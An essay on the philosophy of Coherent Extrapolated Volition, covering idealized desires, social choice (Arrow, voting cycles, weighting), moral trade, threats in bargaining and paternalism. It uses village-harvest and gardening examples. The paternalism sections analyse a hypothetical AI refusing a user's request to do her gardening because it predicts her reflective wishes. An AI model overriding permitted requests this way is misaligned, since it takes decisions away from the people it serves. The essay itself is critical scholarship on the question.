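Learning that a fully informed version of you would love difficult mathematics doesn't by itself give you any interest in it. Beaulieu (1997) answers Rosati by counting a person's ideals among the things that motivate her. The woman who watches television but wishes she practised the cello already has such an ideal, so an advisor who recommends the cello is recommending something she cares about. Someone without that ideal would have less reason to take the advice.

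Norlin adds that Rosati's arguments concern an advisor who knows everything about her options, so they don't apply to every theory of informed desire. Rosati might accept an advisor who knows only as much as the person is capable of knowing. Limiting the advisor's knowledge this way would also help with the chair, but the advisor could then teach people less.

### Why correct wishes at all

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), the philosopher David Enoch asked why, if your wishes are what make something good for you, we shouldn't go by the wishes you already have.

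Enoch compared correcting people's wishes to maintaining a watch. You clean a watch and charge its battery because you want it to show the right time, and the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading *made* it that time, any reading would be right and there would be no reason to clean it. Correcting people's wishes likewise makes sense if the wishes are a way of detecting what is good for them, but ideal-advisor theorists usually deny that there is anything independent to detect. Enoch also rejected the reply that informed wishes give more believable results, because he thought adjusting a theory merely to get the results you want was ad hoc.

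Despite his earlier criticisms, Sobel gave perhaps the best answer. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) compares informing people to running a careful test of which ice cream they like best. The organisers have people clean their palates between flavours, make sure they are equally hungry each time, and vary the order. The organisers don't need to know which flavour anyone ought to prefer. They only want people to taste what is really there. Sobel argues that a wish based on a false picture of something is not, in an important sense, a wish for that thing. Enoch wasn't persuaded, and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

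Sobel's answer works for Fred, who asked for box A only because he pictured a diamond in it. It gives Marta a reason to learn what both sailing and lying on deck are like. But varying the order of experiences works for ice cream because one spoonful hardly changes what you like, whereas a summer on deck may change it. The answer also justifies giving people information better than it justifies CEV's other changes, because making someone think faster or hate less changes the person judging as well as what she knows.

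Another reason for CEV to make those changes is that people may want them. If Fred wishes he hated nobody, an AI that discounts his hatred is following a wish he has now. It doesn't have to assume a right answer independent of what anybody wants. This justification works only if people's wishes about how to correct their wishes are clear.

### Who chooses the corrections

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that one person's reflective wishes are well defined. In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), he considers three ways to decide which improved version of a person counts.

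One approach is to find a procedure that is best for everybody, whatever they want. Full information is the obvious candidate, but it isn't enough to settle a conflict between two things you care about, or to decide whether to trust yourself when you are calm or when you are emotionally moved.

You could instead use the procedure you favour now, but you may be torn about that too. You would then be like a group that can't agree on how to vote, which can't settle the disagreement by voting "in the best way". Even if you do favour one procedure, you might reject it if you saw where it led.

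A problem with letting your improved self choose the procedure is that almost any procedure could produce a self that approves of it. If someone brainwashed you into caring only about paperclips, you might well believe afterwards that the brainwashing had shown you what matters.

Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or errors in logic. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. If her fully informed self has read it, that self is an egoist and glad to be one, but to her present self the book looks like brainwashing. Arbital proposes that the AI use the conditions people themselves would endorse for telling valid arguments from things that merely change minds, such as a spinning pattern that hacks the brain. The pattern is easy to classify, but the novel and Marta's summer on deck are harder.

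Carlsmith concludes that you may consult hypothetical versions of yourself as advisors but don't have to obey any of them. At some point you have to choose what to value instead of discovering it. He thinks such choices come up throughout the process of reflection, not only after you know the facts.

Carlsmith himself offers the best reply. Even if no single version of him is authoritative, hardly any plausible version wants to spend its life eating bricks, so it would be a mistake for him to do so. A vague concept can still have clear cases. Some people are clearly bald, although nobody can say exactly where baldness begins. An AI could act on the wishes that nearly all reasonable versions of a person share, and that may be enough for emergency first aid.

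The versions of Marta differ on how much of the sailing the AI should do, so consulting them won't settle the question. If Carlsmith is right, Marta will settle it partly by choosing, and an AI that predicted her choice and acted on it would be choosing for her. The AI could instead offer her a season at the tiller and a season on deck, let her decide which comes first, and make it easy to change her mind afterwards.

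### From pizza toppings to a life

A person's wishes can also contradict one another in a way that no ranking fits. In Arbital's example, someone prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. Psychologists can produce such circles by choosing three items so that each pair draws attention to a different quality. If this person has mushrooms and will pay a pound for each swap to something better, you can sell them pineapple, then onions, then mushrooms again:

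cost of ending where they started: 3 × £1 = £3

Arbital argues that you can still help someone whose preferences among three pizza toppings form a circle. You could offer all three and see which they pick, or work out which they would enjoy most. You could let them choose and just make sure the pizza isn't poisonous. You could also explain the circle to them and do what they then ask. If their answer varied greatly with how you explained it, you would use one of the other methods instead. It would be less helpful to refuse to deal with them, to give them your own favourite topping, or to give a vegetarian pepperoni because it would taste best.

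Under CEV, an AI is supposed to leave alone any matter on which extrapolated wishes don't cohere. If they seem not to cohere on anything, even whether people want to stay alive, then according to Arbital the programmers have probably chosen a silly way of extrapolating them.

The same kind of circle could arise over how much help to accept. Suppose a man who makes furniture would rather work alone than with an AI, because then the chairs are all his own. He would rather work with the AI than leave everything to it, because he is still involved. But he would rather leave everything to the AI than work alone, because his children would see more of him.

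Explaining to him that his preferences are circular might help him more than it would help someone ordering a pizza. He may realise that he forgot about his children when he compared the first two options, and decide to work alone on Saturdays only. Measuring his enjoyment would help less, because he also cares whether the chairs are his own. Offering him all three options at once would at least let him compare them, but his choice may then change him. Someone who orders onions can order mushrooms next week with the same tastes, but after five years of leaving everything to the AI, the man may no longer be able to make a chair. If each switch takes a year of readjustment, going round the circle once would take him three years, while the person ordering pizza would lose three pounds.

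Letting him choose and keeping out the poison probably carries over best. The AI could protect what he wants in all three cases, such as his health and his time with his children, and could make it easier for him to change his mind. But it is harder to say what counts as poison in a life than in a pizza. If his skill faded so slowly that he never noticed, one version of him might consider the loss harmful, while another might accept it as retirement.

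## Whether many people's reflective wishes agree

Even if everyone's reflective wishes were definite, one person's might be incompatible with another's. Imagine a village where everyone spends three weeks each September picking grapes together by hand. The work is hot and hard on the back. Some villagers love it, and others would gladly never do it again. An AI could bring in the whole crop within days. The villagers might still disagree about whether it should, even if they all knew more and thought it over for years.

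### Facts, hatred and goodwill

Yudkowsky gave several reasons to expect people's reflective wishes to agree more than their present ones do. People may disagree now because somebody is wrong about a fact, because nobody has found the best solution yet, or because of impulses they would rather not act on. These causes would disappear if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were.

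Some disputes about work rest on mistaken beliefs about facts. One villager may oppose grape-picking machines because he believes young people who never pick grapes grow up idle and unhappy. Another may want the machines because she believes picking ruins everyone's back. If both are wrong, learning the facts will bring them closer together. With more thought, they might also find a plan that suits them both, such as having machines pick only the steepest slopes.

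Religious disagreements are harder to settle this way. Observant Jews do no work on the Sabbath, many Muslims fast during Ramadan, and some Christian monks treat manual labour as part of their devotion. Whether God wants any of this looks like a question of fact, but each side expects the answer to favour it. In Yudkowsky's example, terrorists writing an AI accept extrapolation partly because they expect everyone to see the truth of Islam in the end. People can accept the same procedure for this reason and still disagree about what it will produce.

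More knowledge could divide people who behave alike today. Suppose a brother and sister both fast, the sister because she thinks God commands it and the brother because it is a family tradition. If they both became convinced that there is no God, she might stop while he carried on.

One of Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting agreement is that the wishes of groups who hate each other cancel out, as with Israelis and Palestinians, or Catholics and Protestants in Belfast. He wrote that the wishes of people who loved everyone, such as Gandhi and Martin Luther King, add up like the photons in a laser.

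Hatreds cancel only when they have different targets, though. If nine peoples despise a tenth, their hatreds add up too. Contempt for idlers might be an example, since villages that agree on little else may all look down on people who won't work. Yudkowsky could answer that many people who feel such contempt wish they were kinder, just as Fred wishes he hated nobody.

People who wish others well can also disagree about what would be good for them. A grandmother may want her grandchildren to work in the vineyard because picking grapes taught her patience, while her neighbour wants to spare hers the sore backs. Both want the children to flourish, but an AI couldn't tell from that who should pick the grapes.

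### Whether more reflection brings people together

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) argues that long reflection may drive people further apart. Its authors, Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill, compare people today to walkers who have gone ten metres from the same spot. They are still close together, but they may not be after a hundred miles. In a simple model, two people each take one step left or right at random, again and again. The typical distance between them after n steps is √(2n):

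after 100 steps: √200 ≈ 14 steps apart

after 10,000 steps: √20,000 ≈ 141 steps apart

People don't reflect at random, and the facts move them toward agreement. But Moorhouse and MacAskill think that much of today's agreement has causes that may not last. Nearly everyone wants health, wealth and freedom because these are useful for almost any purpose. Once people have as much of them as they can use, they will turn to what they want for its own sake, which may differ from person to person. The villagers all want the grapes in before the rain because they need the money. If an AI guaranteed their income, they would lose that shared reason and be left with their other reasons, which differ.

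Pressure to conform also produces agreement. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. According to the World Values Survey, societies tend to move from traditional to secular values, and from survival to self-expression, as they grow richer. Moorhouse and MacAskill, who cite the survey, suggest that modern economies may favour these newer values, in which case the trend might not continue once human labour has no economic value. Respect for hard work may also depend on somebody needing the work, and researchers cannot yet survey what people think of effort in a world where nobody needs it.

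They also point out that people could still disagree about a lot after settling the main questions. Two people might both conclude that only happiness matters and then disagree about which experiences are the happiest. If there is an objective moral truth, people might learn it and not care. If what is right depends on each person's own reflection, it's hard to see why people with different starting points should all reach the same conclusions.

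However, Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether people would agree on a future close to the best possible. An AI that gives only emergency first aid needs much less agreement. Their argument is a bigger problem for anyone who hopes that reflection will lead everybody to one view of how much people should do for themselves.

CEV's clause about growing up together also involves more than reflection. The summary of Stefan Torges's *How long is the long reflection?* (2026), in Forethought's newsletter, reads "AI can speed up learning, but it cannot speed up becoming." An AI following CEV would predict how people mature, so it wouldn't have to hurry them. But if Torges is right, it would have to wait a long time to check its predictions against real people.

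### Three policies for one harvest

The AI could pick all the grapes (A), help any family that asks (B), or leave the harvest to people (C). Suppose the villagers fall into three equal groups:

- The *leisure* group dislikes picking and wants as much help as it can get. It ranks the policies A, B, C.
- The *choice* group wants each family to decide for itself, but would rather keep the harvest than lose it altogether. It ranks them B, C, A.
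- The *togetherness* group wants everyone in the vineyard. If that's impossible, its members would rather have no harvest than one where half the neighbours stay at home. It ranks them C, A, B.

The villagers vote on two policies at a time:

A against B: leisure and togetherness choose A, which wins two to one

B against C: leisure and choice choose B, which wins two to one

C against A: choice and togetherness choose C, which wins two to one

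Whichever policy the village adopts, two-thirds of the villagers would prefer one particular alternative to it. Each villager has consistent preferences, unlike the furniture maker, whose preferences form a circle. If the villagers vote between two policies and then between the winner and the third, whoever sets the order can decide the result. C wins if the first vote is between A and B, A wins if it is between B and C, and B wins if it is between C and A.

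A cleverer voting method might seem to be the answer. The economist Kenneth Arrow examined this possibility in a 1951 book. As a review reprinted in *Selected Mathematical Reviews* (2022) explains, his problem was how to get one "social ordering" of the options from each individual's ranking. Arrow proved that with three or more options, no method can meet all of these conditions:

- It accepts any combination of individual rankings and always produces a group ranking without circles.
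- If everybody prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how each person ranks those two.
- There is no dictator, meaning one person whose preferences the group always follows.

Majority voting on pairs fails the first condition, as the village example shows. Giving two points for a first place and one for a second fails the third condition, because a person's ranking of some other option can change the points. This method would also produce a three-way tie in the village.

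CEV avoids Arrow's result by using more than rankings. It counts a strong wish for more than a weak one, so it drops the third condition: people could keep the same rankings, and the result could still change if they felt more strongly. Suppose the AI scores each group's liking for each policy from 0 to 10:

| | A: AI picks everything | B: AI helps on request | C: people pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leisure | 10 | 8 | 0 |
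| Choice | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Togetherness | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 12 | 18 | 16 |

B now wins, but this assumes a 10 means the same in every group. If the togetherness group feels everything about the harvest twice as strongly as the others, its scores become 4, 0 and 20. The totals are then 14, 18 and 26, so C wins. Nobody has changed their ranking, and the togetherness group still likes C five times as much as A. The result changed only because the AI compared the groups differently. An AI that could examine brains might make such comparisons better than any ballot, but somebody would still have to tell it what to look for.

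### Whose wishes, and how to count them

Seth Baum, a researcher at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, argues in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that the designers of any AI that follows society's combined views must decide whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them. He thinks each decision can greatly change what the AI does.

In the village, the designers would have to decide whether to count grandchildren who have moved to the city, or seasonal pickers who need the wages. CEV starts with everyone alive and lets them include others later. Baum points out that the people who start with a vote decide who gets one next, as men in the United States did when they first voted to give women the vote. A reader of Arbital thought many other rules were defensible, such as including everyone who has ever lived or weighting people by their present influence.

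Measuring people's views is also difficult. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how much less people value a gain if they have to wait for it. The studies produced discount rates from −6% a year, which means valuing future gains more than present ones, to infinity, which means not valuing them at all. He attributes much of this range to the studies' different methods. In the village, a man may say he loves the harvest but pay his cousin to take his place every year. Whether an AI counted him in favour of hand-picking would depend on whether it asked him or watched what he did.

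CEV would predict what people would want on reflection. Baum doubts that reflection always improves people's views. His example is the philosopher David Benatar, who concluded after careful thought that it is wrong to have children. Baum presumes that Benatar didn't begin by wanting humanity to die out, and thinks reflection made Benatar's view worse.

Combining views can go wrong even when everybody agrees on whom to count and how to measure. Suppose three villages of five families each vote on whether to keep picking by hand:

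families in favour: 3 of 5, 3 of 5 and 0 of 5

counting villages: 2 of 3 in favour

counting families: 6 of 15 in favour

Some people also hold values they refuse to trade for anything. If one villager thinks God commands people to pick by hand, and another thinks nobody may ever make him do it, an AI might measure both wishes as infinitely strong. Baum notes that capping the strength of such wishes would misrepresent the people who hold them.

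Seth Baum concludes that designers can't "let the AI figure it out", because their decisions determine how the AI would go about it. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*. They argue that combining people's views doesn't remove the need for moral judgements about how to weigh things up, and only moves those judgements somewhere else.

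Yudkowsky had accepted part of this in 2004, when he wrote that different reasonable starting points might lead to different final procedures, and that this was fine as long as people ended up somewhere good to live. That is a fair answer for an epidemic, because the AI would stop it under almost any reasonable way of counting. It is less reassuring for the village, where the method of counting could determine whether there is a harvest at all.

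People could also tamper with the views before anyone counts them. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, warns that somebody could shift society's values to bias an AI that follows them. For example, a company selling picking machines might spend years persuading villagers that manual work is shameful. CEV could discount a belief that people would give up once they learned where it came from. But by then some villagers would have come to like having September free, and they might still like it after learning about the company's campaign.

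### When the AI leaves the harvest alone

Under CEV, the AI should act only where people's wishes agree and leave the rest to them. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone would want the AI to stop a machine from turning them into paperclips, but not to interfere with their pizza toppings. This restriction also lessens the trouble with Arrow's theorem, because the AI doesn't need to rank every option.

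Pizza toppings are an easy case because each person can choose their own. Grape picking is harder because my harvest changes if my neighbour stays at home. Leaving the village alone also means choosing C, although two-thirds of the villagers prefer B. If machines had picked the grapes in the next valley for twenty years, leaving that valley alone would mean keeping the machines, even if its people had the same wishes. The rule of leaving people alone therefore favours whatever they are already doing.

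The harvest might not survive even if the AI left the village alone. If a third of the families bought their own machines, the togetherness group would get something like B, the result it likes least. If the AI banned the machines, the leisure group would have to go on picking. In each case, the group that lost out could accuse the AI of taking sides.

Even so, if the AI stays out, the villagers can argue, try things and change their minds without a vastly more powerful party overruling them. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to keep options open when people hadn't yet decided. That might justify a small intervention, such as making sure that somebody still knows how to pick and prune by hand, because a village can give up hand-picking at any time but may struggle to start again after fifty years without it. But if keeping the option open meant refusing help to people who hate picking, they would have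 sore backs every year.

Arbital also suggests how to help two people who want different things. If you can bring only one kind of juice, it should be one they both like. If there isn't one, it should be a juice that one of them likes and the other doesn't much mind, with a coin toss or something similar to decide whose preference wins. The village could likewise pick by hand one year and use machines the next. Each side would get something, though this wouldn't satisfy anyone who thinks hand-picking is a religious duty.

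### Trading instead of agreeing

People who disagree can sometimes do better than taking turns. Moorhouse and MacAskill discuss *moral trade*, in which each person does something the other wants for moral reasons. In their example, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob about litter, so he agrees to recycle if she stops littering, and both think the world has improved.

Suppose that half the villagers want to pick by hand and care mainly about the old terraces, while the other half want machines and care mainly about the big fields on the plain. Each side gives 10 points to getting its way in the place it cares about and 2 to getting its way in the other:

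dividing both places equally: (10 + 2) ÷ 2 = 6 points for each side

hand-picking on the terraces, machines on the plain: 10 points for each side

Moorhouse and MacAskill think there could be enormous gains of this kind in future, because advanced AI could find the trades and make the agreements reliable. They imagine one group building the world it wants in the Milky Way while another does as it likes with the other galaxies. A contributor to *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* describes a possible trade between a group that thinks a great future must be recognisably human and one that thinks it must be radically different from anything human.

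Trade helps less when people care about the same thing. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that two people who worship different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. If everyone in the village cared mainly about the terraces, they would have to go back to taking turns. Trade also requires both sides to have something to give, and if a few people held all the power, the rest would have nothing to bargain with. Under majority rule, a village might ban what a minority treasured. And someone who wants nobody anywhere to give up manual work won't be content with preserving it on one hillside.

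### A majority of selfish people

Yudkowsky considered a world in which only 20% of people are kind, even after reflection. The other 80% wouldn't vote for their own suffering, but they might vote to let anyone with enough computing power create conscious beings and torture them.

Arbital calls this the "selfish bastards" problem. In its version, 90% of people would approve of owning artificial people as slaves and would want it strongly enough to outweigh a determined minority. This would be an ugly way to settle the dispute over the harvest, since the villagers would have leisure while beings made for the purpose picked the grapes. Forethought's essay adds that designers could make such beings willing to serve and unable to complain, so nobody could rely on them to protest.

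Yudkowsky guessed that most people wish they were better, though he called his reasoning worthless because it rested on intuition. He also argued that anyone who calls humanity rotten is comparing it with something nicer, and that this standard comes from a human mind. CEV is meant to find such standards and follow them, but it may not be able to follow them if only a few people hold them.

Arbital proposes checking for this in three stages:

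1. The AI works out the CEV of everyone alive, as though nobody were going to check it.
2. It works out the CEV of the people who contributed to the project, weighted by how much they contributed. This second CEV can only approve or reject the first. If it approves, the AI acts on everyone's CEV.
3. If it rejects the first CEV, the AI starts again with everyone but leaves out the parts of people's reasoning that would ignore others' wishes and welfare if they had unchecked power. The contributors' CEV votes again. If it still rejects the result, the AI shuts down safely.

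The AI also disregards any hope the contributors have of getting something better at a later stage, because they are supposed to judge only whether the result is too horrible to allow.

Arbital describes leaving out the callous reasoning as a kind of poetic justice, because people who think the powerful may ignore others can hardly complain when the powerful ignore them. A villager who only wants a machine to do the picking would lose nothing from this exclusion.

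However, only the contributors would have a veto. They would probably include many engineers and investors, who might have unusual opinions about manual work. If they found a life of grape-picking unbearable, they could reject a world that most people wanted. The procedure relies on them to distinguish what is horrible from what they merely dislike.

### Bargaining with people who want to do harm

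A few cruel people could be as dangerous as a selfish majority. A parliament like the one suggested for Marta's different selves could also combine everybody's wishes, with one delegate for each person. In Bostrom's version, no random draw settles the vote, but the delegates bargain as though one would and any of them might get to decide everything. Bargaining this way gives small groups some power. Without it, the narrowest majority could do whatever it liked to everyone else.

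Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, showed that this arrangement gives enormous power to people who want to hurt others. Yudkowsky added numbers in his note on Arbital accepting the point. Suppose that 1% of people would create a hell for everyone else, worth −100 to each victim, while the other 99% would create a good world, worth +1. If the draw took place, one of the 99% could expect:

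0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01

If getting nothing counts as 0, the 99% would do better to hand over all the world's resources in return for being left in peace. They would accept still worse terms to avoid a worse hell. If that hell counted as −1,000, the draw would be worth 0.99 − 10 = −9.01 to them, so they would prefer a certain −9.

In Cederborg's example, a tiny number of fanatics sincerely believe that all heretics deserve to suffer. The heretics' delegates vote for a dreadful punishment because it is better than a small chance of a far worse one. There is almost no limit to how bad the punishment can be, since a clever enough AI could always come up with something worse to compare it with.

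The same thing could happen in a small group. If one person in five is cruel, the draw is worth 0.8 − 0.2h to each of the others, where h is the harm that person would do them. This is negative when h is greater than 4. A village of five families could therefore end up using its harvest however the one spiteful family wanted.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also worry that even a few threats, if carried out, could cancel much of what people gain from trade, particularly if causing harm takes few resources and harm counts for more than good. They admit they haven't studied the subject closely. There is little public writing about it, partly because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them.

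Alternatively, the delegates could assume that the AI will do nothing unless they all agree. The 1% could then no longer threaten anyone with the draw, but they could still block every plan, including emergency first aid.

Cederborg suggests a different change, in which the AI would ignore any wish about a person unless she would approve of counting it or it expressed concern for her well-being. The AI would then ignore the fanatics' wish to punish heretics and a villager's wish to see his lazy neighbour Luca sweat. It would also ignore the togetherness group's wish to have Luca in the vineyard, because its members want him there for the sake of the harvest rather than for his own sake. His grandmother's wish would still count, whether or not Luca approved, if she wanted him to pick grapes because she thought it would do him good.

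## Whether the standard is too paternalistic

Luca's grandmother wants him in the vineyard because she thinks picking grapes will do him good, but he would rather stay in bed. If an AI got him up at six for her reason, he could fairly call it paternalism. An AI that ignored his grandmother and followed only Luca's own reflective wishes might wake him too, because a better-informed Luca would want to go.

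Paternalism, as Suber (1999), in *Paternalism*, explains, means acting for another person's good without that person's consent, as parents do for children. People argue about it because the aim is kind and the method is coercive. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin gives a more exact definition. You act paternalistically towards someone by doing something, or by failing to do it, if:

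- it interferes with their liberty or autonomy;
- they haven't consented;
- you do it only because you believe it will improve their welfare, or otherwise promote their interests, values or good.

Suppose Nora has a large garden and asks an AI to look after it. The AI predicts that if she knew more about gardening and about herself, she would want to do the work herself, so it refuses. The argument that CEV is too paternalistic has four premises.

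1. The AI acts on what Nora would want after reflection.
2. She doesn't want that now.
3. She hasn't consented to it.
4. Acting on it interferes with how she runs her life.

Therefore, the AI overrides her for her own good.

An AI that overruled Nora could be paternalistic even if it understood her values perfectly and, as a defender of CEV might say, was only serving them. Dworkin's definition covers interference meant to promote a person's values. Under the definition in *Internal and External Paternalism*, acting against someone's will is enough, though acting contrary to their values or with indifference to those values also counts.

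### Forced ease and forced struggle

The robots in Jack Williamson's 1947 story "With Folded Hands" protect people from harm, pain and distress at the cost of their liberty. Such robots would take the spade from a man with a bad back who loved digging. Yudkowsky didn't expect programmers to produce a world like this, because he thought anyone careless enough to choose such a goal would probably get the technical part wrong too and kill everyone.

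An AI following CEV should let the man keep digging with his spade, because it would take people's wish for freedom into account. If he would still want to dig after learning what digging did to his back, the AI would have no reason to stop him. But because the AI would look past what people ask for, it could also force them to struggle. It might refuse to help Nora because she would later be glad of the effort, much as a philosophy department requires its students to take logic.

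It is harder to say whether refusing help interferes with anyone's liberty. A neighbour who won't weed Nora's garden leaves her as free as she was. Dworkin finds the liberty condition the trickiest of the three. He asks, for example, whether a wife limits her husband's liberty if she hides her own sleeping pills because he might kill himself.

The AI's refusal would matter more than the neighbour's if the AI had replaced every gardener in the district. It would clearly interfere if it stopped a company from selling Nora a gardening robot. Dworkin calls this *impure paternalism* because it restricts sellers in order to protect buyers. Forced ease usually involves taking something away from somebody, while an AI can force people to struggle just by doing nothing. That makes forced struggle easier to excuse, and people might take longer to notice it.

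### Mistakes about means and mistakes about ends

Dworkin also distinguishes two views about which mistakes other people may correct. A *weak paternalist* would interfere only with bad ways of pursuing a person's own ends. If a man is about to jump out of a window because he believes he will float to the ground, a weak paternalist would hold him back, but would have to let him jump if he were doing it because he thinks it's important to be spontaneous. A *strong paternalist* would interfere with mistaken ends too, and might make a motorcyclist wear a helmet even though he really cares more about the wind in his hair than about his safety.

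CEV's "knew more" clause mostly deals with mistakes about means, such as Fred's choice of box A. The clause about being more the people we wish we were can also change a person's ends. If Nora already wishes she were less lazy, the AI can count that wish without bringing in anything foreign to her. But if she would acquire the wish only after decades of imagined growth, an AI that acted on it now would be replacing her end with a different one. She would find little comfort in the fact that the new end belonged to a later version of herself.

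### Consent that nobody gave

CEV's defender can also say that Nora would agree if she knew what the AI knows. Philosophers call this *hypothetical consent*, the consent someone would give under conditions that don't hold. People often accept it in emergencies. If a man is about to drink from a glass that you know contains poison, you knock it out of his hand.

*Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (Enoch, 2017) starts with an unconscious patient who will die without a blood transfusion. Doctors normally need consent to give one, but it seems permissible here because she would surely have agreed if she had been awake. In another example, loosely based on one from John Stuart Mill, you hold someone back from an unsafe bridge. You can't warn him because you don't share a language and the interpreter hasn't arrived.

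Enoch explains why these cases are puzzling. Consent changes what other people may do because somebody actually gives it. A runner who would have won under other conditions doesn't deserve a medal for that, and similarly, hypothetical consent seems to be "no consent at all", as he puts it, paraphrasing the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Hypothetical consent may also be unnecessary. If the patient would have agreed because she wants to live, that wish already seems to justify the transfusion.

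But he thinks hypothetical consent sometimes matters. A second unconscious patient is a Christian Scientist whose religion forbids transfusions. She would benefit from surviving just as much as the first patient, yet the doctor has more reason to hesitate. A third patient would have refused only because needles make him anxious. Enoch thinks the doctor may treat him, since the anxiety is probably something he would like to overcome, whereas the Christian Scientist's faith is part of how she sees herself. Enoch is sure that saving her would be more troubling, though not that it would be wrong.

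Nora's request could resemble either patient's refusal. If she wants the AI to do the gardening because she is afraid of looking clumsy in front of the neighbours, and wishes she weren't, her request is like the refusal of the patient who fears needles. She may instead believe that after forty years of work a person has earned some rest, and be glad she believes it. An AI following CEV should notice the difference, because it would consider which of her wishes she wants to keep. It would therefore have less reason to overrule her than the charge assumes.

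Enoch rejects the idea that the difference between the patients lies in how they would feel afterwards. Even if the Christian Scientist turned out to be perfectly happy about the transfusion, giving it to her would have been more troubling than giving it to the man who feared needles. An AI that made Nora dig in April couldn't justify this just by predicting that she would be grateful in October.

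Enoch argues that hypothetical consent can serve *non-alienation*, which is roughly living in keeping with your own deep commitments, but not *sovereignty*, which is having the final say yourself. When someone refuses sex, for instance, it makes no difference that they would have agreed in other circumstances. An AI that predicted Nora perfectly could give her a life that suited her, but she wouldn't have chosen it.

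In the emergencies where people accept being helped without their consent, the helper has no chance to ask. An AI able to follow CEV would speak every language and think very fast, so it would have this excuse less often than a human rescuer. It might have another excuse if Nora's reflective wish were so far from her present outlook that she couldn't understand any explanation of it. But she might then live the rest of her life without an explanation she could understand, whereas the man at the bridge has to wait only until the interpreter arrives.

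### "I still want the work done for me"

Suppose the AI explains, and Nora replies that she has heard the argument and still wants the work done for her. Under what Dworkin calls *soft paternalism*, you may hold the man back from the bridge only to find out whether he knows about the danger and is acting voluntarily. If he knows and wants to cross anyway, you must let him, even if he means to kill himself. A *hard paternalist* would sometimes still stop him. A soft paternalist would not interfere further once Nora had answered.

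Nora has thought about being wrong and has accepted the risk, so her answer is different from a refusal to listen. Yudkowsky imagined a man named Fred who won't consider that the diamond might be in box B, and won't discuss what should happen if he is wrong, but who would be indignant to find box A empty. Fred's wishes are muddled, so a helper can't satisfy him just by obeying him.

Nora might well give the same answer after any amount of reflection. CEV doesn't assume that everyone would value hard work on reflection, and if she would still want a rest, the AI should weed the garden. Her reflective wishes might also depend on whether she tried gardening or leisure first, as Marta's did with sailing. Then the AI would have no definite wish to weigh against her request.

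In the remaining case, the AI is confident that she would want to do the gardening herself. Her request still carries some weight under CEV, though a prediction that she would later be horrified could outweigh it. Few people would be horrified that they had let someone else do the weeding, so the AI would probably grant the request. It would be more likely to refuse someone who asked for help gambling away his house. But Yudkowsky gave no threshold, and a person can't know in advance which of her requests the AI would overrule.

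How Nora came to have this preference may also matter. Philosophers call wishes that people form by adjusting to limited options *adaptive preferences*. Enoch, in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, argues that a preference isn't autonomous if an injustice played an appropriate role in causing it. If Nora's school kept girls out of its gardening class and told them they had no gift for it, her wish to leave the garden to others might fail this test. That would be a good reason to offer her lessons, but not to make her garden, because the original wrong was that other people decided for her what she would do.

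A more promising defence of overruling her draws on a view Dworkin describes, that interference is justified if all of us would agree to it with suitable knowledge and motives. We might agree to compulsory seat belts because we know that we care too little about the future, or to brief interventions against suicide because we know that depression can distort anyone's judgement. CEV has much the same structure, and people might well want it to save them from certain disasters, but they are less likely to want it to save them from an idle summer. If Nora did want that, she could tell the AI so in January, which would be actual consent.

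### The friend and the genie

Yudkowsky called this danger an obvious moral hazard. He held that a friend should defer to Fred once Fred has heard the argument, and by that rule Nora's neighbour would have to accept her answer. He added that nobody should believe a politician who claims to be following Fred's volition while Fred protests. He thought society recognised an exception for parents dealing with children.

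He wanted different precautions for a machine like the genie that grants Fred's deadly wish. But he wanted friends to hold back because they guess badly and like to meddle, and an AI might have neither fault. If those were the only reasons for deferring to Nora, a sufficiently good AI wouldn't need to defer to her.

They aren't the only reasons if it matters that Nora decides for herself. Mill, whom Dworkin quotes, thought that a man's way of laying out his life is best "because it is his own mode". One can make room for this by treating being overruled as a cost in itself:

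value of overruling = (chance of being right × gain) − (chance of being wrong × loss) − cost of being overruled

Suppose that the AI is right 99% of the time and that being overruled costs a person 5. Stopping a man at an unsafe bridge gains him 100, or wastes 1 if the bridge was sound. Making Nora garden gains her 4, or loses her 4 if the AI has misjudged her:

bridge: 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 1 − 5 = 93.99

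garden: 0.99 × 4 − 0.01 × 4 − 5 = −1.08

Even perfect accuracy would raise the result for the garden only to −1. The numbers are invented, and the loss from being overruled would be smaller for someone who doesn't mind it. Many followers of Kant would reject the calculation altogether. According to Dworkin, they often hold that denying an adult the right to decide treats her merely as a means to her own good, however mistaken her decision is.

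A powerful AI's mistakes would also be harder to escape. Nora can stop answering calls from a friend who misjudges her, but an AI that misjudged 1% of 8 billion people would wrong 80 million who had nowhere else to go. So Yudkowsky was right that a genie needs different precautions, but they should make it more restrained in some ways, as well as less restrained in others. His example shows why an AI should refuse to carry out a fatal wish, but it gives the AI no reason to make people do things. CEV partly reflects this by requiring more caution about bringing things about than about preventing them.

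### Growing up to vote

Yudkowsky denied that CEV would take control away from people. He saw it as an advantage that humanity would never hand over its destiny to an external god. He thought direct votes would be a bad way to run the world for now, because what people decide often doesn't match what they would want on reflection. He found it elegant that the switch to direct voting, as people matured, would follow from the procedure itself without a special rule.

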